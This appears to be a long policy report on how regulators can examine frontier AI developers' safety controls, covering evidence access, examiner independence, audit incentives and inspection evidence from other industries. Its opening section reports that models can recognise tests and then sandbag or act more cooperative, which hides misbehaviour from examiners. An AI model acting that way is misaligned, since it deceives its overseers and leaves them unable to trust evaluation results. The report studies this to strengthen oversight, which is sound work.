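Even the right model may behave better during an examination than in service if it can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that such a model may deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, or appear more cooperative than it normally is. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) reproduces an early example in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly recognised that it was being tested and decided not to misbehave.

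The problem has grown. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the rate of awareness was 1% to 2% for that model and 20.6% for experimental models that developers had trained further by reinforcement learning. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed models' awareness and rarer when they increased it. The percentages depend on the tests, so an examiner can't assume they apply elsewhere. The experiments are more worrying because they suggest that recognising a test makes a model behave better.

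Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 2% of all other tasks. If it recognised none of the 299 tests, the examiners would almost certainly see some misbehaviour. If it recognised 80% of them, the expected rate of misbehaviour across the tests would fall to 0.4%, and the examiners would have about a 30% chance of seeing none. If it recognised every test, running more of them wouldn't reveal the misbehaviour.

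A misuse classifier is less likely to cause this problem, because it normally only scores each request. The risk is greater for claims about what a capable model would do without supervision. A release gate can fail if the manager relies on misleading results. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need white-box access. O'Brien also recommends keeping models' reasoning readable by humans and strengthening safeguards after release. Examiners can check that reasoning for signs that a model suspected a test, and they can study logs of real work as well as their own tests.

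### Who chooses the evidence?

A developer can also mislead examiners through what it chooses to show them. In its pilot with Transluce, for example, OpenAI approves the evaluators who come on site, supplies their devices and selects the internal tests they see. Even an honest selection can mislead, because an engineer asked for a typical alert may pick a tidy one.

Suppose a developer has ten internal reports on its classifier, two of them bad. If the developer chooses three to hand over, the examiners may see only good ones. If the examiners get a list of all ten and choose three at random, they have a 53% chance of seeing at least one bad report, and choosing five raises that to 78%. Random sampling of logs works for the same reason, but only if the list of logs is complete.

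Examiners can check for omissions by comparing records that different people keep for different purposes. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing public documents with private ones, and accounting for the developer's use of computing power. A developer with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours to use in April. If its listed training runs and customer traffic account for 6.5 million, the examiners should ask about the other 700,000. The chips may have been idle or under repair, or the developer may have trained a model that it left off the list. Electricity records could help show which. Brundage and colleagues caution that this accounting is technically difficult and that less intensive audits will probably have to take the developer's figures on trust.

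Employees can point out records that the examiners didn't know existed. They "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR. Examiners should choose whom to interview from a full staff list and speak to them without a manager or company lawyer present. They should also interview more people than they need, such as all twelve members of a team, so that the developer can't tell who disclosed a problem. If they interview only one engineer and report an unapproved exemption the next day, the developer will know who told them.

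Some employees won't talk even then, so they need a way to report problems directly to the regulator, along with legal protection from retaliation. Brundage and colleagues also propose bounties for staff who report concealed information. Bounties could encourage people to risk their careers, but an examiner would have to check their claims because they would stand to gain from making them.

### What to infer from a refusal

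A developer may refuse to provide some evidence altogether. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an "adverse inference" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, meaning that they treat the refusal as a sign that the evidence is unfavourable. Suppose examiners think there is a 20% chance that the classifier's logs would reveal a lapse. If developers with a lapse refuse access half the time and those without one refuse 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of a lapse to:

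(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56%

If privacy law gave developers a good reason to withhold such logs, and 40% of those without a lapse refused, the chance of a lapse would rise only to 24%. So examiners should ask for the reason and offer a safer way to view the logs before they conclude anything. If the developer rejects that offer, that is much stronger evidence of a lapse.

The paper cites auditing standards to support adverse inference, but those standards are milder. Under them, accountants who are denied access qualify or withhold their opinion rather than assume the worst. A regulator could do likewise in its report and also treat the refusal as grounds for a wider examination. Brundage and colleagues also want a fair process for settling disagreements over access, since some requests will be excessive.

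### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about whether employees can safely speak to outside reviewers. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

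*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. In September, OpenAI began investigating a press report about the design of its Astra model. The company's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and METR has since hired him.

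OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for violating "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. It had not approved Signal for such conversations, but said the use of Signal wasn't the only reason for the firings. It has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

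All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but "talking to METR was my job", as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported. Balesni said he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it first. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

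The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have records it can't release for legal reasons, and the researchers are partly relying on conversations that outsiders can't check. But even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because those employees can't see its evidence either. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to evaluators. He has an interest in the dispute and is reporting what others told him, but their fear would be understandable.

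In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the researchers asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators and to state clearly how employees may work with them. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that an OpenAI research leader wrote to staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. The terms OpenAI announced in November, which include a list of approved employees, give staff a clearer rule but not a private way to raise a problem, which is what an examiner most needs.

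American banking law goes further by forbidding a bank to fire or otherwise punish an employee for giving a federal banking agency information about a possible violation of the law, and the employee can sue. A similar law for AI would give employees a legal right to talk to an examiner, and a developer that fired someone for doing so would have to defend its reasons in court. The law wouldn't protect someone who leaked trade secrets to a reporter.

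### Why developers limit access

Developers have reasonable grounds for limiting some access. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little, Hindustan Times reports. AI companies fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times. That concern is greater when the same small group of experts reviews several competitors.

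Customers' conversations may contain medical details or business plans, and privacy law can restrict who sees them. Legal privilege protects confidential advice that lawyers give a company, but the company may lose that protection if it shares the advice with outsiders. Export controls can prevent foreign nationals from seeing some technical information. The model's weights need the tightest protection, since stealing them would bypass every other safeguard.

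These concerns often affect only part of the evidence. Examiners of the classifier must read some customers' requests, but they don't need the customers' names or the main model's architecture. Privilege covers lawyers' advice about an incident but not the underlying facts, so examiners don't need the advice if they can get the logs and interview the engineers. American banks can give their supervisors privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. Lawmakers could extend this rule to AI developers, who would then have less reason to withhold such documents from a regulator.

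### Secure rooms, devices and enclaves

Other industries already let outsiders study secrets under controlled conditions. Before a merger, companies often put sensitive files in a "clean room", a separate physical or digital space open only to a "clean team" whose members take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar rooms for AI audits, along with monitored devices and dividing the work so that no auditor sees everything. Auditors who leaked information could face lawsuits and professional penalties. For material too sensitive to share directly, an AI system could produce a summary, though examiners would have to check that it left out nothing important.

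The METR and Redwood researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring worked under some of these conditions, using OpenAI's devices and accompanied by its escorts. Such arrangements protect the developer better than the examiner, because a developer that owns the laptop may be able to see which files an examiner opens and which tests she runs. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy too, partly to keep their unpublished tests from the developer. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also look for safeguards that protect both sides when evaluators examine a model's internals remotely.

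A secure enclave could provide this protection. It is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer loads its encrypted model and the examiner loads her encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and releases only the results that both sides agreed in advance to share, so the tests stay hidden from the developer and the model's weights stay hidden from the examiner.

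Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this method with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer. An enclave would suit the 299 test requests well, but not an open-ended investigation in which examiners decide what to look at next after each result, and it can't replace an interview.

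### What the public gets to see

Secure access lets examiners see more, but it doesn't determine what they can tell the public. American bank supervisors keep nearly everything confidential. Examination reports, ratings and matters requiring attention (MRAs) remain the supervising agency's property even when the bank has a copy. A bank can share them with its directors, employees and certain advisers, but generally needs the agency's permission to share them with anyone else. The Freedom of Information Act also lets the agencies withhold examination reports from the public.

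This secrecy encourages managers to be frank with examiners and prevents a critical report from starting a run on a bank that could have fixed its problems. It also stops a bank from advertising a good rating. But the public can't judge the bank's condition or the quality of its supervision. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors didn't know about its 31 open findings, and the Federal Reserve published the letters describing its weak liquidity management only after the bank had failed.

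The case for secrecy is different in AI than in banking, because customers who leave a developer over a faulty classifier don't cause the kind of damage that a bank run does. Details of a weakness that attackers could exploit should still stay secret, but only until an examiner has validated the repair.

Reviewers can also indicate how much the missing material matters. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An AI regulator could include a similar statement with each result. It could also publish the subject and date of every examination, the number of open findings and how long each had been open. The public would then know that the classifier had an overdue finding without learning which requests get past it.

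## Who has the expertise and independence to examine?

Access is of little use to an examiner who can't interpret what she sees or has reasons not to report it. Few people can test a frontier developer's safety controls, and many of them have worked for a developer, own shares in one or might want a job at one. A regulator therefore has to find enough skilled people and decide who chooses them, who pays them and which outside interests are acceptable.

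### The skills one examination needs

No single specialist could examine the misuse classifier in the running example. The table shows a plausible team, with illustrative figures for the work involved.

| Skill | Work on the classifier | People | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Compare versions and settings; build the search for harmful requests | 2 | 12 |
| Adversarial testing | Try to get past the classifier | 4 | 8 |
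| Biology | Read the 2,400 flagged requests | 2 | 4 |
| Statistics | Choose the samples and pass criteria | 1 | 3 |
| Information security | Check that the logs are complete and unaltered | 1 | 4 |
| Interviewing and compliance | Question staff and trace approvals | 1 | 4 |
| Leading the examination | Set the scope, weigh the evidence and write the report | 1 | 8 |

This comes to 12 people and 43 person-weeks. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues similarly assume in *Public vs Private Bodies* that collecting evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors.

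Banks, accounting firms and security companies already employ people who can do several of these jobs. People who can defeat a frontier model's safeguards, or tell a weapon-maker's question from a biology student's, are much harder to find. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They want evaluators to prove their skills in independent tests, including the ability to recognise when evidence doesn't support a conclusion. No organisation yet certifies AI evaluators in this way.

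### What regulators have now

The EU AI Office's safety unit has just over 40 people, who also have to read developers' documents and respond to incidents. If they each worked 44 weeks a year and spent half that time on examinations, they would have time for about 20 examinations of this size a year. But if only two of them could do the adversarial testing, the office could complete only five a year without outside help.

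Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both tested frontier models, but neither has a regulator's powers. The British government gave the institute's predecessor £100 million in 2023, while Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the body that became CAISI. These old figures don't show how many people either body could now assign to an examination.

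New York's office, by contrast, belongs to a department that already examines banks and insurers, but it will need to hire or borrow people who can test a classifier. Developers will pay part of the cost.

### Lessons from nine industries

Stein and colleagues compared nine existing audit regimes to work out which AI audits a public body should do itself. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and electricity networks. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe or uncertain, checks were expensive and information was sensitive. Private auditors did most of the work on radio devices and company accounts, where there is a lot to audit and potential harm is lower.

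From these cases they derived a three-step method for choosing an auditor:

1. Decide how critical the audit is, based on the size and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking and the sensitivity of the information.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently, given the number of audits.
3. Choose the type of auditor that best fits both answers.

For AI, they conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in testing for critical risks when the tests require access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle most reviews of governance and security, as well as black-box tests. On this reasoning, the regulator should help run the attack on the classifier, while a private firm could check whether managers approved each exemption.

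Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of auditing staff. They took staff numbers from American public bodies in the nine industries and scaled them to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. They call this a rough first estimate and acknowledge that industry size may not match the demand for audits. If revenue grew tenfold, this method would produce an estimate of ten times as many auditors, even if the number of developers stayed the same.

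An estimate based on workload gives a lower figure for targeted examinations alone. If a regulator examined ten controls a year at each of five developers, and each examination took 43 person-weeks, it would need about 49 full-time examiners. Full audits, continuous monitoring, follow-up and management would require more staff, so a total in the hundreds is plausible.

The mix of staff matters as well as the number. Technical specialists make up more than 70% of the US Food and Drug Administration's auditing teams, because the agency assesses complex products itself. A regulator that only oversees private auditors can employ more generalists.

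The nine cases are better evidence of how governments divide the work than of how they should divide it, because Stein and colleagues didn't measure whether the regimes were effective, and politics and history also shaped the regimes.

### Four ways to staff an examination

A regulator can use its own examiners, appoint outside experts, let the developer hire reviewers, or combine these in a mixed team.

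| Arrangement | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's own examiners | They don't depend on the developer for income, and the regulator keeps what they learn | Slow to build; government pay may not attract scarce specialists |
| Experts the regulator appoints | The regulator can buy specialist skills when it needs them | Tendering takes time, and the experts may also want work from developers |
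| Reviewers the developer hires | Quick to arrange and flexible | Reviewers have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again |
| A mixed team | Public examiners make the judgement, and outsiders supply the missing skills | The examiners must know enough to challenge the specialists |

A mixed team would be best for examining the classifier. The regulator's staff could lead the examination, conduct the interviews and check the logs, while outside specialists attack the classifier. Stein and colleagues suggest that such a team might also include senior representatives of the developer. These representatives could explain how the system works, but they shouldn't have a say in the findings.

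### Skilled-person reviews in Britain

British financial regulators have long been able to use outside experts to review firms. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) require an independent review of a firm by a "skilled person", typically a consultancy or accounting firm. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers, has the same power.

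Either the FCA or the firm under review can appoint the reviewer, but the FCA must approve the firm's choice. In both cases, the FCA sets the scope and the firm pays. The reviewer reports to the FCA, which decides what to do next.

In the financial year 2025/26, the FCA used this power 31 times. It appointed the reviewer in five cases and let the firm under review do so in the other 26. Eleven reviewing firms carried out all the reviews. Twelve reviews were about financial crime and eight about controls and risk management, but only one fell under technology and information management.

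The 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million, or £2.5 million each on average. Three of them were insurance reviews, which cost £624,784 in total, or about £208,000 each, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). The other 16 averaged about £2.9 million. A large AI developer could easily afford a review at either price, but a small one might not be able to.

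This model would let an AI regulator order a review of a classifier without permanently employing biologists and adversarial testers. The regulator would still need enough expertise to ask the right questions and recognise a poor answer. When the control protects against severe harm, it would be safer for the regulator to appoint the reviewer itself. A reviewer chosen by the developer has some reason to please the developer, but also has a reason to satisfy the regulator, whose approval the reviewer will need in future cases. The British figures don't show which incentive is stronger.

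Kalkar and colleagues propose adapting the model for disputed findings. A panel that took no part in the original review would give a second opinion, and a reserve fund would pay for it. Lawmakers would need to define when a regulator could call for one.

A regulator also needs to know which reviewers are competent. California enacted SB 813 in September 2026. Under the law, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five independent verification organisations.

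### The Gujarat experiment

A large experiment in India tested what happens when the company under review no longer chooses or pays its auditor. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

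As safeguards, the rules already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same factory and let the regulator disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably skipping some of the required measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected about half of them for four changes:

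- **Random assignment:** The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- **Central payment:** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund.
- **Back-checks:** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- **Accuracy bonuses:** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

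The old system produced misleading reports. Auditors reported that 93% of the factories that kept it met the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

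The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't just due to better auditors joining the experiment. Some false reporting remained under the new system, where 39% of particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the final audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the reduction, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's utilities, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The average effect also depended partly on a few very high readings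 in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halved the effect.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution rose sharply in the reformed group when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300.

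### Would these reforms work for AI?

In the experiment, the same audit firms reported more truthfully when factories no longer controlled their income and someone checked their work. The same probably applies to AI, because a reviewer who hopes for another contract from a developer has a similar incentive to report favorably. Developers, like factories, may also need to expect real penalties before a truthful report changes what they do.

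Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only three organisations could mount a serious attack on a biosecurity classifier, each would expect to review the same developer again soon, and one or more might have a conflict of interest. New reviewers would also need time to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a lot of time to learn about each client.

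Back-checks are also harder than in chimney testing, where two chemists should get similar readings from the same chimney. Two skilled teams can honestly differ on whether they can get past a classifier. A second team could reliably repeat the traffic counts, the file comparisons and the review of 299 sampled requests. For adversarial testing, the regulator could mix simulated cases into reviewers' ordinary work, a method from forensic science that Kalkar and colleagues recommend. With the help of a few senior staff at the developer, it might plant a harmless but unapproved exemption and see whether the reviewers find it.

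A small field also needs a higher rate of back-checks. Suppose a reviewer judges eight claims in a year, and each has a 29% chance of being falsely marked as compliant, as in Gujarat. Back-checking two at random would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one false report, while back-checking six would have an 87% chance. The higher rate would be affordable if there were few reviews in total.

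### Separating payment from choice

AI developers currently choose their own evaluators and often pay them. This arrangement proved dangerous in credit rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another.

Brundage and colleagues want payment never to depend on an audit's result. They don't think this is enough, because auditors may still fear losing future work or access, and they also want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client. In other fields, a common warning level is when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A reviewer with equal income from each client would need at least ten clients to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%. There may not be that many frontier developers, in which case a specialist reviewer would need other kinds of work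 or a different source of payment.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that would collect fees from developers and pay reviewers for completing agreed stages of work. Its administrator would choose the reviewer. A developer could object to a reviewer because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but could not simply ask for someone else. Reviewers would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

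American law requires public companies to fund the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that help fund the government's review of their products. A voluntary fund would be less secure. Meta, for example, put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta for more money.

A central fund would shift the power to choose reviewers to its administrator, who could favour familiar firms or select the cheapest bid. Kalkar and colleagues therefore recommend published rules, rotation among qualified reviewers and yearly outside audits of the fund. They acknowledge that many of the bodies in their plan don't exist yet.

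### Career prospects and familiarity

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. One cause is career prospects. An examiner who could earn several times her government salary at a developer may avoid a finding that would embarrass the company. The same prospects might instead lead her to do especially thorough work, to show a future employer how skilled she is.

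Familiarity can have a similar effect without any prospect of a job. An examiner who works with the same engineers for years may come to trust their explanations and stop checking them. Researchers cited by Kalkar and colleagues have observed that AI evaluators and developers' staff often already know each other and share similar ideas about risk. They may therefore overlook the same dangers, even if they are all honest.

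**Rotation** moves examiners to another developer before they become too close to one, but it also wastes some of what they have learned. If an examiner needs six months to understand a developer's systems, she spends a sixth of her time learning them if she moves every three years, and half if she moves every year. Rotation also isn't enough by itself. In Gujarat, a three-year limit didn't stop auditors from filing false reports while factories still chose and paid them. At Silicon Valley Bank, a new team found weaknesses in 2021 that earlier examiners had missed, but the new team was also larger and more specialised.

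Cooling-off periods prevent examiners from joining a developer right after reviewing it, and former employees from reviewing their old employer right after leaving. But these periods also make government jobs less attractive and keep out people with recent knowledge. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, so someone who waited two years could be about 12 releases out of date.

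Bans on equity keep examiners from profiting when a developer's value rises. They are easy to follow when shares trade publicly, but former employees of private companies may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. If a ban covers only the developer under review, an examiner with shares in a rival could still gain from a harsh report.

Second reviews can catch a bad judgement whatever its cause, but they take up scarce experts' time. Repeating a quarter of the classifier examination would use about 11 person-weeks that the same people could spend on another control.

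Regulators can also forbid reviewers to sell advice to the companies they examine, just as American law bars financial auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Without such a rule, a reviewer could find a fault and then earn more by fixing it. The rule reduces small specialist firms' income, which is another reason to pay them properly for the review.

### Would strict rules exclude the best reviewers?

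Brundage and colleagues warn that many frontier AI experts own shares in frontier companies, and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under review but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. Recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. Kalkar and colleagues support a stricter rule excluding anyone who directly owns shares in the company or whose immediate family does.

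The number of experts that a ban on owning shares would exclude depends heavily on which companies it covers. Suppose there are 100 qualified experts and five developers, and ten different experts own shares in each developer. A ban on owning shares in the developer under review would exclude ten experts from each examination. Extending the ban to shares in any developer would also keep out rivals' shareholders, but it would exclude all 50 shareholders, half the pool.

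The shortage doesn't justify relaxing the rules for the whole team. Plenty of people without ties to a developer can compare logs or interview managers. The lead examiner needs enough technical knowledge to question the specialists, but she doesn't need to have built a frontier model. Strict rules for her and anyone else who decides the findings would therefore exclude relatively few essential people.

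Adversarial testing is more difficult because it needs the scarcest skills and makes it easiest for a biased tester to hide a lack of effort. If a tester with shares in the developer reports that she couldn't get past the classifier, nobody can be sure how hard she tried. But if she finds a request that gets through, another examiner can repeat it in minutes and confirm the weakness.

A regulator could therefore use experts with disclosed conflicts of interest to look for weaknesses, but not rely on them to clear a control. A former employee could tell the team where the classifier is likely to fail, and testers without ties to any developer could then carry out the attack that the conclusion depends on. The lead examiner would have to sign the findings and explain how she had checked the specialists' work. As more independent testers gained experience, the regulator could allow experts with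 conflicts in fewer cases.

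## Do examinations between audits work, and when is continuous supervision needed?

Skilled, independent examiners are worth their cost only if they make the companies they examine safer. Researchers have studied whether examinations do this in workplaces, factories and banks, but not yet at AI developers. Examinations can find faults that companies then correct. They can also deter faults, because companies may take more care when they expect to be examined. But examinations can do harm if a company moves effort towards whatever the examiners check and neglects everything else.

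### Random inspections in California

It's hard to measure what inspections achieve because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. A factory that has just had a serious accident is more likely to get a visit, and it is probably more dangerous than its neighbours. Its accident rate may also fall the next year simply because the previous year was unusually bad. Ordinary comparisons between inspected and uninspected firms can therefore be very inaccurate, as the *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns. (OSHA is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator.)

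In one programme, California's workplace safety agency avoids this problem by randomly choosing some of the workplaces it inspects. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no discernible effect on employment, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

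The sample consisted of single-plant firms, which may respond differently from a large AI developer. Injuries are also common enough to count, unlike the disasters that misuse classifiers are supposed to prevent. The result combines detection with deterrence, since a firm might have repaired a hazard that the inspector found or become more careful in case the inspector came back.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), by the same three researchers, found a similar effect in a federal programme that had also allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a 9% reduction. The researchers estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would help most.

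The Californian result did not surprise Brad Hammock, a lawyer who represents employers. "The bigger story would be if it wasn't having an effect", he said in *The evidence is in*. An experiment in India came close to finding no effect.

### Extra inspections in Gujarat

Some of the researchers who ran the Gujarat experiment on private auditors also tested whether the state's own inspectors should visit factories more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to allocate the extra visits at random but could still choose its other targets.

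In an earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) reported that plants in the group assigned extra visits were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution limits. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, and the plants complied only slightly more.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits did little because they went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. In their simulations, the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This estimate depends on their model of how plants and inspectors behave, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct result.

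An AI regulator should therefore let experienced examiners choose most of their subjects but keep some examinations random, because examiners can't target a problem that nobody suspects. Duflo and colleagues also found that the Gujarat regulator had poor information about pollution, even though it chose its targets well. Suppose an AI regulator carries out 12 examinations a year, and targeted ones achieve three times as much as random ones. Choosing three of the 12 at random would reduce the total benefit by one-sixth, from 36 units to 30, but the regulator would learn something about controls it had no reason to suspect.

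A new AI regulator would probably be worse than Gujarat's experienced inspectors at choosing what to examine. Early on, it might therefore lose little by choosing more of its subjects at random, and it would learn from the results where to look later.

### What happens when bank supervision weakens

Banking provides evidence about longer-term supervision. In 1983, the American regulator of thrifts (savings institutions that mainly made home loans) moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff didn't go with it, so thrifts in Texas and nearby states suddenly received much less supervision. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that these thrifts then took more risks than thrifts elsewhere, and that their failures cost more.

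The move is useful to researchers because the thrifts' own behaviour didn't cause it. But the same region later suffered a severe property bust, so the result depends on how well the researchers separated the effects of the move from those of the bust. The office also lost both examinations and day-to-day supervision, so it is impossible to tell how much each had contributed.

Two other studies compared banks that received different amounts of supervision. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, even if they would not rank among the largest in another district. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) found that these banks had less risky loans than similar banks elsewhere but didn't grow more slowly or earn less. *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Rezende and Wu, 2014) compared banks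 just above and below the size at which examinations became more frequent. The banks examined more often lost less on loans and earned more.

These results suggest that supervision can reduce risk without costing the firm much. They also give some reason to worry about the American decision to let more community banks wait 18 months between examinations, although the banks in Rezende and Wu's study were much smaller than the newly eligible ones.

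### Deterrence and misplaced effort

Publicizing examination findings can deter faults at companies the examiners never visit. OSHA used to issue press releases about workplaces it had fined heavily. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) found that these releases led nearby workplaces in the same industry to break fewer rules, and estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. This is a reason not to keep AI examinations entirely confidential. But there are so few frontier developers that most would already expect an examination, so publicity might add less.

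Deterrence also requires a penalty larger than what a company saves by neglecting a control. Suppose a developer can save $2 million a year by leaving alerts unread. A $3 million fine would outweigh that saving only if the developer expected at least a 67% chance of being caught. With a $600 million fine, which is 3% of yearly sales of $20 billion, a 0.33% chance would be enough. More frequent examinations can't make up for a fine of $1 million, because the developer would save money even if examiners caught it every year.

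Companies may also improve their behavior only while someone is watching. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studied American air-quality monitors that took readings every six days on a published schedule. Satellite data showed dirtier air on the days without readings. The readings were accurate, but they covered only days when people had a reason to keep the air clean.

An AI developer could respond in the same way to a regulator that always examined the same control. Suppose a developer has ten controls, each with a 20% chance of being deficient, and examiners look only at one of them, a classifier. The developer moves engineers from the other nine controls to the classifier, which lowers the classifier's chance of being deficient to 10% but raises each of the others' to 22%. The expected number of deficient controls rises from 2.0 to about 2.1, so the developer is slightly less safe even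 though its examination results improve. If the regulator chose its subjects less predictably, the developer would have less reason to move its engineers.

### No study of narrow examinations

No published study appears to isolate the effect of limited-scope examinations from that of full ones. OSHA distinguishes comprehensive inspections from partial ones, which cover only certain hazards. But it often carries out partial inspections after a complaint or accident, so comparing the two would introduce the selection bias that the random trials avoided. The bank studies measure supervision as a whole. A regulator therefore can't assume that a targeted examination would reduce failures by 9%, or by any other known amount.

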